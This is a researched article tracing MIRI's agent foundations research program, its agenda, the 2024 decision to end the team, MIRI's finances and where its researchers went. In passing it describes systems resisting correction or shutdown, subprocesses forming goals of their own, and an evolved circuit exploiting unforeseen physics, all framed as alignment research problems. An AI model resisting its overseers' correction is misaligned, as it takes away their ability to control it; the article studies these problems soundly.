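# What happened to MIRI's agent foundations research after MIRI stopped funding it

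## What agent foundations research is and how MIRI came to lead it

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, beliefs, goals and trust are. Its researchers want to reason precisely about AI systems that do not exist yet, especially ones smarter than their makers. They work mostly with logic, probability and decision theory. For about a decade their main employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which parted with its Agent Foundations team at the end of June 2024.

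Gillen makes a case for the research in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the 2026 announcement of a successor to MIRI's group. He writes that most engineers can reason about situations nobody has seen yet and design for them. He argues that AI researchers cannot do this but will need to, because a superintelligent system would keep learning, changing itself and dealing with other agents after its makers finished testing it.

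An experiment from 2002 illustrates the same point on a small scale. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds designs by mutation and selection, to produce an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that design on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, took the case as a warning that good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave when it can find plans its programmers never imagined, so somebody must also understand why it should keep behaving well.

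### Agents inside the world

Standard theories of rational choice are a poor starting point for that understanding, because they place the agent outside the world it acts on. The clearest example is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in. It gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long the weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. AIXI can't be run on any computer, and the environments it considers contain nothing that can alter it.

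*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, is made of the same kind of parts, and can modify herself. Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent like Emmy.

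The obvious repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. This idea went largely unexamined for a long time. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers usually assumed that it fails but had not proved it.

Demski and Garrabrant split embedded agency into four problems, which they warn are heavily entangled.

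Decision theory, in this setting, is the study of what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The usual method rates an action by conditional probability, P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action). If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the ten, then P(take the five) is 0 and the value of taking the five is 0/0. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the five whenever it proves that the five pays more, and it proves "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". It then takes the five, which makes the statement true, because "I take the ten" is now false and in logic a false premise implies anything. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that such an agent always finds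 this proof if it has enough time to search.

The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can model a world that is bigger than the agent and contains it. Because the agent is part of the world, its model can affect what it describes. If the builders of an unfinished road will see any map of it and build so as to prove the map wrong, no map can be correct. The world is also too big for Emmy to store even one complete hypothesis about it, but Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete hypotheses and discards those that the evidence contradicts.

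Robust delegation concerns how an agent can hand its goals to a successor more capable than itself, much as a monarch shapes the heir who will later rule. People face this problem when they build an AI system, and an AI system faces it when it rewrites itself.

Subsystem alignment means keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. An agent that builds houses might start a subprocess whose only goal is to build stairs, and would then have to stop it from pursuing stairs at the expense of the house. Giving the subprocess the full goal does not help much, because it would then face the same problem of building a whole house. Such subprocesses can also arise unintentionally, since a search through a rich enough space of programs may turn up one with goals of its own.

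### The technical agenda and deconfusion

MIRI had written down most of these questions by 2014. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals worth giving it, and making sure that it helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. MIRI released the agenda that December with a supporting paper for each of six topics, listed in its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Four of the topics belong to the first challenge: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and "Vingean reflection", or reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. The other two were value learning and corrigibility, which means that a system lets its makers correct it or shut it down without resisting. The name "Agent Foundations" dates from 2016, when MIRI retitled the paper to distinguish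 it from a newer agenda on machine learning.

Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that met four conditions: researchers could make progress at once, few people were already working on them, solutions would help with alignment in particular rather than with AI in general, and nobody could safely leave the work to AI systems. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because an active community already studied it. They did not discuss one side effect of choosing problems that few others worked on, which was that hardly anyone else funded that work.

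Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model of success. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No one can build the full tree, but a programmer can use the description to understand what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence. They conceded that application has come before theory in many fields, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. They also acknowledged a gap in their argument. To trust a system, one must know what problem it is meant to solve and why that particular system solves it, and no one can know the second until someone builds the system.

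MIRI hoped to gain what it called "deconfusion", which Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, defined as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He used the example of infinity. In 1700, even the best mathematicians had no coherent answer to what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". Students can learn one now because Georg Cantor and others sorted out the concepts. Similarly, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later wrote down in a few equations, which other people could then build on.

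By this standard, a result can succeed without anyone using it. Logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, had no practical relevance to machine learning researchers, and Soares wrote that it was not supposed to have any. It mattered to him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do this. The standard is coherent, but outsiders can hardly apply it. Soares reported that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it expressed excitement about logical induction, and he admitted that the evidence of deconfusion was mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. A donor or university department more or less had to share MIRI's view of the problem to recognize the results as progress.

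Five lines of research grew out of these questions:

- Decision theory, together with the study of games between programs, asks how an agent should choose when others can predict it, copy it or read its source code.
- Work on logical uncertainty and trust asks how a reasoner should treat claims that logic has already settled but that it has not had time to compute, and when it can rely on a reasoner stronger than itself.
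- Work on world-models and concepts asks how a limited agent carves a large world into variables and ideas that it can use.
- The learning-theoretic agenda, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads, seeks provable guarantees for learning agents, in part through "infra-Bayesianism", a form of Bayesian reasoning for worlds that none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes.
- Corrigibility research looks for designs that accept correction and shutdown even though most goals give a system a reason to resist.

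### A small center

MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and until 2004 it consisted only of Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI's *2013 in Review* says that most of its effort between 2006 and early 2013 went into outreach, including an annual conference. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematics. MIRI (2013) explained that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach with a prestige it could not match, and that mathematicians would work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker from MIRI also said that the organization had to start making technical progress because no one else would.

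At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Much of the year's public mathematics came out of five workshops, which 35 different researchers attended. Fifteen of them had doctorates and three held faculty posts; the rest were largely graduate students and independent researchers. MIRI used the workshops partly to evaluate potential hires, and expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014. It also hoped that the others would continue the research on their own, but acknowledged in its review of the year that they had done less independent work than it had hoped. This was an early sign of how much the research depended on MIRI paying researchers, although a single year's workshops cannot show whether more patient support for outsiders would have changed the outcome.

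MIRI also had looser ties to people outside its salaried staff. It gave some of them the title of research associate. An undated MIRI staff page lists two, Kosoy and the Oxford-trained mathematician Stuart Armstrong, both with positions at other organizations. Through a program called MIRIx, which ran until 2024, MIRI reimbursed people anywhere in the world who organized their own workshops, including gatherings of friends who read its papers together over snacks.

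In 2015 MIRI also opened a discussion board to the public, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which had been running privately for several months. MIRI's announcement, *introducing intelligent agent foundations forum*, lists posts by its own researchers and by outsiders such as Paul Christiano and Vladimir Slepnev. Many early users came from a closed email list on decision theory or from the group blog LessWrong, according to the forum's opening post, *welcome new contributors*. In 2018 the AI Alignment Forum replaced this agent foundations board with one that its founders, quoted in EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, intended as a hub for alignment research as a whole.

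People outside MIRI were working on such questions all along. The email list grew out of a workshop MIRI held in 2010, but most of the progress on it came from people MIRI did not employ, including Wei Dai, Slepnev and Armstrong. In academic AI, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published a series of papers in 2011 and 2012 on agents embedded in their environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites their finding that an unpredictable agent may earn more reward than a deterministic one. Wolfgang Spohn had done related work on decision theory, and Moshe Tennenholtz on games between programs.

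In its own review, MIRI found earlier related work for every open problem that Yudkowsky had described. But it argued that researchers with other motives could work very close to the problems MIRI cared about and still produce nothing of use to it. Those researchers might have disputed that judgment, but it describes MIRI's position fairly well. MIRI was not alone in having these ideas, but it was unusual in paying people to work on them full time as a single AI safety problem.

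### Engineering and secrecy, 2016 to 2020

Even MIRI soon divided its research between agent foundations and other work. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the machine learning agenda and assigned it about half of the researchers' time. In 2017 MIRI moved toward projects that relied much more on programming, and it later hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. One aim of the new program was to find foundations for optimization that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the trial-and-adjustment method behind modern machine learning. Soares described the program as approaching the old problem from new angles. It appealed to MIRI partly because good engineers could contribute, whereas MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by finding a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI also continued its work on embedded agency.

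In November 2018 Soares also announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most new results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. His main worry was that a real understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Nobody could tell in advance whether it would. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which bounds rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, in which case MIRI should publish widely. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't classify pictures by itself but underlies the programs that do. He wrote that researchers who knew this had begun to shy away from promising ideas, and that they reported thinking more freely in private. Writing for outsiders also took time away from research.

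Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to get criticism from other scientists and to raise money, because prospective donors would see less of its work. He hoped to reduce the effect on recruitment but expected the full effect on the other two. The agent foundations researchers could still publish, and Demski and Garrabrant's survey came out the same autumn. The engineering program stayed largely private. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep MIRI's main efforts there. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for another plan.

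## Why MIRI ended the team

MIRI gave up on its private engineering program three and a half years before it gave up on agent foundations. When Soares wrote in December 2020 that MIRI's research push had largely failed, he meant only the work begun in 2017, not agent foundations. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out that work badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the program, and others moved to new experiments, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020).

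In the same post, MIRI named two agent foundations projects as its most interesting public research of the year: Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism. "Cartesian frames" is a model in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation.

One of Soares's arguments did apply beyond the 2017 program. He wrote that alignment research has a deadline, because somebody may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, before anyone knows how to make it safe. He therefore argued that researchers who are moving too slowly should drop their project and look for a faster one, even if they still see merit in the theory. MIRI wrote in its *December 2020 Newsletter* that it would look for approaches more likely to solve the problem. By that standard, MIRI could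 also drop agent foundations, however good its theorems were.

### From reduced support to none

Through 2021 and 2022, MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan, debated with other researchers and wrote up their general views. They kept funding the Agent Foundations team at the same size but did not try to expand it, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. They also grew more pessimistic. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone" and that people could only hope for a miracle and prepare for one.

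Two things changed MIRI's strategy in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, which made them think that AGI might need few or no further advances. The public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI became less hopeful about a technical solution and slightly more hopeful about a political one. It still considered its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan was worse.

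MIRI's leadership changed at about the same time. In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, would replace Soares as chief executive, and Soares became president. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications, as Harlan Stewart reported in its April 2024 newsletter.

In the January 2024 update, Bourgon named three objectives for MIRI: to push for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to continue to invest in research. He expected the first two to take priority over the third. But he also wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programs and expanding the research team, partly to communicate its results better. The update did not indicate that the Agent Foundations team would end in less than six months.

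MIRI hinted at its reasons in footnotes, reporting in one that Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first, for instance by uploading them to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. This is a much stronger claim than saying the research was going slowly.

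Another footnote, headed "Lisa comments", contains a dissent from inside the organization. Its author is almost certainly Thiergart, the only Lisa whom Bourgon thanks in the post. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but believed that research was its greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and the metrics behind them. She expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI labs than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

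In her dissent, Thiergart mentioned agent foundations as experience that MIRI could draw on to produce theoretical frameworks for regulation. This was not quite a defense of the team's existing research, since somebody working on the logic of self-trust or the structure of concepts would have had to change subject to fit that plan. Still, she was managing MIRI's research, and she disagreed with the overall choice almost six months before the team left.

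In April Stewart repeated that MIRI was continuing to support various technical research programs. But the new hiring was for a technical governance team, which then consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett and hoped to reach five to eight people by the end of the year. On May 29 MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that stated its priorities more bluntly, ranking policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical alignment. The strategy's objective was to get major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

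MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on June 14, that the Agent Foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would part ways with MIRI at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. That August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

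Demski also wrote that the decision process, and later his search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. MIRI was therefore discussing the team's future in some of the months when it publicly described its research as continuing. That does not make the assurances false, since the leaders may not have made up their minds and MIRI did keep some alignment research going. When a forum user, Roko (2024), asked about MIRI's activities, a member of the communications staff replied that there was still some alignment research, "though much less than before". But outsiders who relied on the January and April statements had no reason to start looking for money or a new host for the team until MIRI told them, with about two weeks left.

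### The reason MIRI gave

According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results within the relevant timeframes, and they turned to other priorities. The team depended on MIRI for its salaries, and the word "sponsored" suggests that it also depended on the continued confidence of these two senior people.

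MIRI objected to the speed of the research, not its quality. It called some of the work "stellar" and said that the team had made a real attempt at one of the most important problems humanity faces. In the comments on MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), an employee went further and called the team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee was giving a personal opinion and had an interest in MIRI's reputation, but the opinion is consistent with the announcement.

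In a poll MIRI took in the fall of 2023, most of its researchers estimated when AGI would arrive. The median estimate was 9 years away and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. These figures come from researchers across MIRI, not specifically from Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI had already worked on agent foundations for a decade. Someone who thought that another decade at a similar pace would leave the main questions open, and that engineers would then need more time to apply any answers, could reasonably conclude that the work would come too late.

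A commenter on the January update disputed the premise that slow progress in the past predicts slow progress in the future. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades searching for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but did not take the last step. Such a field looks stuck to outsiders until somebody finds the right concepts, and then it moves quickly.

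The commenter's argument is a fair reply to anyone who treats ten years of modest results as proof that the problem is hopeless, but it is weaker as a forecast. The commenter cites Einstein, Newton and Darwin as examples of sudden progress, and famous successes can't show how often a confused field stays confused. The argument also doesn't favor the Agent Foundations team in particular. The commenter worried that MIRI had anchored on its own assumptions, and wanted more people with different ones. A funder who agreed might have kept the team or spent the same money on people outside MIRI.

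MIRI's senior leaders considered two ways of keeping a connection with the team. One was to change what the team worked on. MIRI did not describe the new focus, although Thiergart's footnote gives some idea of what it could have been. A change of focus would have preserved jobs but not necessarily the research, since Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the questions the team was studying.

The other option was to turn the team into an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a project with no legal entity of its own. The group would have run on restricted funding, which can be spent only on a stated purpose. MIRI compared the arrangement to the one it had with AI Impacts, another research group. It then wrote only that parting ways "made the most sense", without saying what was wrong with either option. The omission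 matters more for the second, because doubt about the research is a good reason not to pay for it out of general funds but a poor reason to refuse to process other people's donations to it. There may have been other good reasons, such as the administrative burden or the researchers wanting to be separate, but MIRI mentioned none in its announcement.

### Whether money forced the decision

MIRI's financial accounts do not support the explanation that it ended the team because it was short of money.

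MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Spending was highest in 2020, when its staff was largest, and lowest in 2022, after it had scaled back its research. For 2024, MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million and end the year with $16 million in reserve.

MIRI described this sum as enough for just over two years, its usual target. That estimate allowed for growth; at the 2024 rate of spending, $16 million would have lasted almost three years. In 2025, the year after the team left, MIRI expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million, roughly $1 million more than in 2024, as it hired for communications and technical governance. It had also planned a formal fundraiser for 2024, its first since 2019, but dropped the idea because it did not urgently need the money.

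In June, MIRI's leaders expected reserves to fall below two years' spending by December. That didn't happen, because expenses were lower than planned and the stocks and bonds in which MIRI held most of its reserves did well. MIRI did not say how much of the saving came from no longer paying the Agent Foundations team. Even so, expecting to have a little under two years of reserves did not force MIRI to close a department within weeks.

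MIRI's income was less secure than its savings. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave $4.38 million, more than two thirds of the support MIRI listed that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000 and other donors gave about $1.1 million. By the end of 2024 MIRI did not know how many of its earlier funders, who had paid for alignment research, would also pay for advocacy. That uncertainty could have been a reason to save money, but it came from the new strategy, and MIRI could have reduced it by keeping a research team that the old donors recognized.

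Money did become tighter later. MIRI (2025) expected its 2025 spending to total about $7.1 million and to end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more, which was $6 million short of two years' reserves at its projected 2026 budget. It then held its first fundraiser in six years. By then the team had been gone for about eighteen months, and MIRI was spending mainly on communications and governance.

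The employee who praised the team also said that people at MIRI ask whether a project is worth doing and, if it is, how to find the resources, so projects seldom compete for shares of a fixed budget. This is one employee's impression. If it is accurate, MIRI ends a project when its leaders no longer believe in it, which matches the explanation in the June newsletter. The team's salaries may still have been a significant expense, but MIRI could have paid them for longer and preferred to spend the money on something else.

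### The argument over a pause

When MIRI posted the newsletter on LessWrong, one commenter found the decision surprising even on MIRI's own terms. The commenter accepted that restructuring a team of theorists made sense if MIRI had become an organization that campaigns for a pause in AI development. But they argued that a pause is useful because people do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would refuse even to act as fiscal sponsor for research on problems that it thinks somebody has to solve. If MIRI's answer was that enhanced humans should solve them, the commenter wrote, then MIRI should want to give those "superbabies" as much earlier work as possible. The commenter also asked how Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues would support themselves.

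Another commenter raised the same objection, arguing that the goal should be to maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights into alignment. By this measure, a year's delay achieves nothing if the rate is zero. The commenter later allowed that working only on the pause could make sense if the pause were nearly complete and had no end date, but saw no clear way for MIRI to bring that about.

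Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at MIRI, replied to the first of these comments. He wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more in future, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting the work themselves. He added that he considered the existence of such research net-positive. He states on his forum profile that his comments reflect his personal views unless he indicates otherwise, so this remark isn't evidence that Soares, Yudkowsky or Bourgon agreed.

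He also said MIRI was open to both alignment research and other work, whether it might be valuable with a pause or without one. A project had to be promising and either suit MIRI or be unlikely to happen anywhere else. Agent foundations seemed to meet the last condition, since hardly anyone else was funding it, so MIRI must have judged it not promising enough. One reader asked how high that bar was, and whether MIRI meant that nobody should prioritize such research or only that MIRI had more important things to do. The answer mattered to other donors because the first view would be a reason not to fund the team either, while the second would be a reason to step in quickly.

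The appeal to timeframes is much weaker if MIRI gets the pause it is campaigning for. Agent foundations may well be too slow if nobody pauses AI development and AGI arrives within about ten years. But Bensinger wrote elsewhere that a well-designed pause might, with luck, give humanity "quite a few decades", which is ample time for slow theoretical research.

MIRI's leaders could resolve this in two ways. They could consider a long pause so unlikely that it hardly affects the value of the research, which would fit how low they rated their own chances. Or they could rely on the view in the January footnote that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment, however much time they have. That view, which Soares and Yudkowsky held, makes the decision much easier to understand, but MIRI did not mention it when it announced the team's departure.

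It still does not address the point about prior work. In Soares's own comparison, Maxwell needed Faraday's notebooks before he could write his equations. A small group of specialists is also hard to reassemble once its members have taken other jobs. The critics were more persuasive here, at least in arguing for cheap support such as fiscal sponsorship, but they did not show that agent foundations deserved MIRI's own money more than its new projects did.

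Some people who cared about the research welcomed the separation. One commenter initially thought it was a really bad move and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that theorists should be ready in case there is a limited period when AI systems can speed up their research. After talking with the team, the commenter decided not to publish the letter, concluding that the researchers would be better off in an institution devoted to agent foundations, where they could raise their own money and set their own agendas, than inside one "which was not hopeful about their work". Another commenter thought both sides could gain, because MIRI could take more controversial political positions without affecting the researchers, and the researchers could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

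These are good reasons for the team to have its own home, and they would have applied even if MIRI had been more optimistic. But that home did not exist yet. Under the fiscal sponsorship that MIRI rejected, the group could probably have had most of the same freedom while it looked for a permanent host, though it would have remained publicly tied to MIRI. Instead, MIRI, the team's main employer, was about to stop paying for the research before anyone else had agreed to. The unpublished letter's author had spent a few weeks trying to arrange another fiscal sponsor and expected this to work for most of the individuals. The group had not yet settled on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

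## How far staffing fell

MIRI's June 2024 announcement named only Garrabrant, but its hiring notices and staff pages list most of the other members of the Agent Foundations team. Researchers can leave MIRI and find grants, so MIRI's headcount doesn't show how many people overall are paid to work on agent foundations. Agent foundations can also shrink as a share of alignment research without losing anyone, because the rest of the field has been growing quickly.

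### The team at MIRI

Benya Fallenstein joined MIRI's research team in 2014, and Garrabrant was the main author of the 2016 paper on logical induction. MIRI hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff from Google in March 2017 (MIRI 2017). Eisenstat had been working on automatically constructing deep learning models, and came to MIRI to study the foundations of reasoning and agency. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had collaborated on logical induction, joined that June while on leave from a doctoral program in logic at Berkeley. MIRI also recruited Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, mainly for agent foundations.

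Other people who joined around then are harder to classify. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) introduced Nick Tarleton, who had studied decision science and worked with MIRI on the consequences of proposed AI goal systems. But he had also been lead architect at a search startup, and MIRI was starting its engineering program that year. The count below excludes him.

The best roster from before the split is a copy of MIRI's *Our Team* page from December 2024. It lists five people who worked on agent foundations: Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski. The page was out of date, since Garrabrant and Demski had left five months earlier. It names Bourgon as chief executive, so it dates from late 2023 at the earliest, and it probably reflects early 2024 better than December. MIRI called its list of research staff "non-exhaustive", so five is a minimum.

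A copy of MIRI's *Team* page from May 2026 has only two of the five, Eisenstat and Fallenstein, both with the job title "Research".

| Date | Agent foundations staff at MIRI | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Herreshoff, Benson-Tilsen, Demski; possibly Bárász | Hiring notices and later biographies support the first five. Demski and Bárász had agreed to join, but their starting dates are less clear. |
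| 2020 | Garrabrant; very likely Fallenstein, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski | MIRI singled out Garrabrant's work that year. The other four are an inference from the rosters before and after. |
| Early 2024 | Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen, Demski | Garrabrant and Demski are certain. The other three depend on a list that MIRI called non-exhaustive. |
| December 2024 | Eisenstat and Fallenstein; possibly Benson-Tilsen | MIRI still listed all five, but Garrabrant and Demski had left. |
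| May 2026 | Eisenstat and Fallenstein | Both are on the staff page, which does not describe their research. |

The table omits Soares and Yudkowsky, who were running MIRI, and the outside research associates, Kosoy and Armstrong. It also omits Katja Grace, who studied social and historical questions about AI at AI Impacts. MIRI's total headcount can't replace a list of names, because in 2020 it also included the engineers on the private program.

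Going by these names, MIRI's agent foundations staff fell from at least five to two while its total staff grew. The older page lists 14 people on staff, and the one from May 2026 lists 26, counting the leadership but not the outside directors. The older page was incomplete, so the growth may be smaller than these totals suggest. Ten of the 26 work in communications, writing or outreach, and four work on technical governance.

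### Where the researchers went

- Scott Garrabrant left at the end of June 2024 to work independently, and is a member of the team that Resolution announced in 2026.
- Abram Demski left at the same time, continued his research independently while he looked for money, and is on the Resolution team too.
- Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was gone from MIRI's staff page by May 2026 and is not among the five people Resolution announced.
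- Sam Eisenstat was still on MIRI's staff page in May 2026, and is also on the Resolution team.
- Benya Fallenstein was still on MIRI's staff page in May 2026 and is not on the Resolution team.
- Marcello Herreshoff was missing from MIRI's list by early 2024, so he had probably left before MIRI ended the team.

After losing his job, Demski expected to keep working on agent foundations, particularly on when one intelligence can trust another, because several people, some of them inside MIRI, had told him it would be better to continue roughly what he had been doing.

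Eisenstat and Fallenstein still appear on the 2026 page, which complicates Demski's statement that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. An oversight is possible, since MIRI forgot to remove Garrabrant and Demski in 2024, but it is less likely this time. By May 2026 MIRI had removed Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen, along with managers such as Thiergart and Duleba, and had added many newer employees, so it would be odd if it had left exactly two former members of the team on the page by accident.

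MIRI more likely dissolved the team but kept employing two of its researchers, which would fit Bensinger's remark that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. The word "eliminated" would then be accurate for the team but not for all its researchers. MIRI would also still have been paying for some agent foundations work, since Eisenstat published a theory of concepts called "condensation" in 2025. It is unclear from Fallenstein's title whether she was still working on her earlier questions.

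In 2026, Gillen named Eisenstat as a member of the Resolution team, but MIRI also listed him on its staff page. Eisenstat may have moved during the year, or MIRI may have been slow to remove him from the page. If he has moved, Fallenstein is the only one of the five still at MIRI.

The 2026 page also lists Max Harms as a researcher, and he has published on corrigibility. MIRI did not list him with the earlier team, but corrigibility was part of its original agenda. Under a broader definition of agent foundations that includes corrigibility, MIRI had three people working in the field in 2026.

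Resolution's team has five members, as many as MIRI listed in early 2024. Three of them, Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat, were also on MIRI's list, so the old group has partly reassembled about two years after MIRI let it go. The other two are Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen plans to recruit experienced researchers soon and junior ones later.

### Estimates for agent foundations as a whole

A yearly survey of technical AI safety gives rough staffing estimates for each research agenda, in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. The survey began with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* in 2023. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) followed, and then Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). These are the estimates for the entries closest to agent foundations:

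| Entry | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds form similar concepts) | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Behavior alignment theory (including corrigibility) | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | no entry | no entry | 1–10 |
| Dovetail, a group led by Alex Altair | no entry | 2 | under "Agent foundations", with no estimate |
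| Tiling agents (trust between an agent and its successors) | no entry | no entry | 1–10 |

The three entries with estimates in every edition add up to 7 FTEs in 2023 and to between 5 and 23 in both later years, so the total could have more than tripled or fallen by two. Only the learning-theoretic agenda has a precise figure throughout, and its slight growth doesn't show what happened to Garrabrant's and Demski's colleagues at MIRI.

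A staffing range of 1 to 10 often means little more than that somebody is working on the topic. The 2024 reviewers gave that range for Altair's group, then corrected it after he commented on the review that the right number was 2, averaged over the year. They had spent about an hour on each entry, and Arb Research spent about two hours in 2025, so most of the other ranges probably weren't checked as closely.

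The 2023 and 2024 editions have no "Agent foundations" entry, and their chapters on theory don't name Garrabrant or Demski. The 2024 edition lists MIRI under "Miscellaneous". The 2025 edition, the first to cover a period entirely after MIRI ended the team, has an "Agent foundations" entry with eight names, including Demski's and Eisenstat's, and a separate entry for tiling agents with only Demski's. The change in headings alone does not show that the field grew after MIRI, its main employer, dropped it.

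The reviewers changed their categories. According to Arb Research's *Methodology* page, the 2025 entries are grouped more by type of solution and less by charismatic leader. Some people, including Demski and Eisenstat, appear in several entries, so adding up the estimates counts them more than once. Altair was listed under "Understanding optimisation" in 2023, had his own entry in 2024 and was listed under "Agent foundations" in 2025.

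The reviewers also rely on public information, and admit that they mostly cover research that is already clear enough to write a paper about. So they are likely to miss work in agent foundations, where people can spend years on a question before they have a theorem, and even more likely to miss MIRI's private research. When Demski left, he wrote that highly secretive work had made him feel somewhat burned out and that he hoped to publish more openly. His research could therefore become easier for outsiders to count even though he had lost his salary.

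### Agent foundations as a share of the field

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations working on technical AI safety. He estimated the FTEs at each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications, and called the final figure for each "an intuitive guess". His total for 2025 was 604 FTEs at 67 active organizations. Another edition of the post gives 620, but its table lists Apart Research twice.

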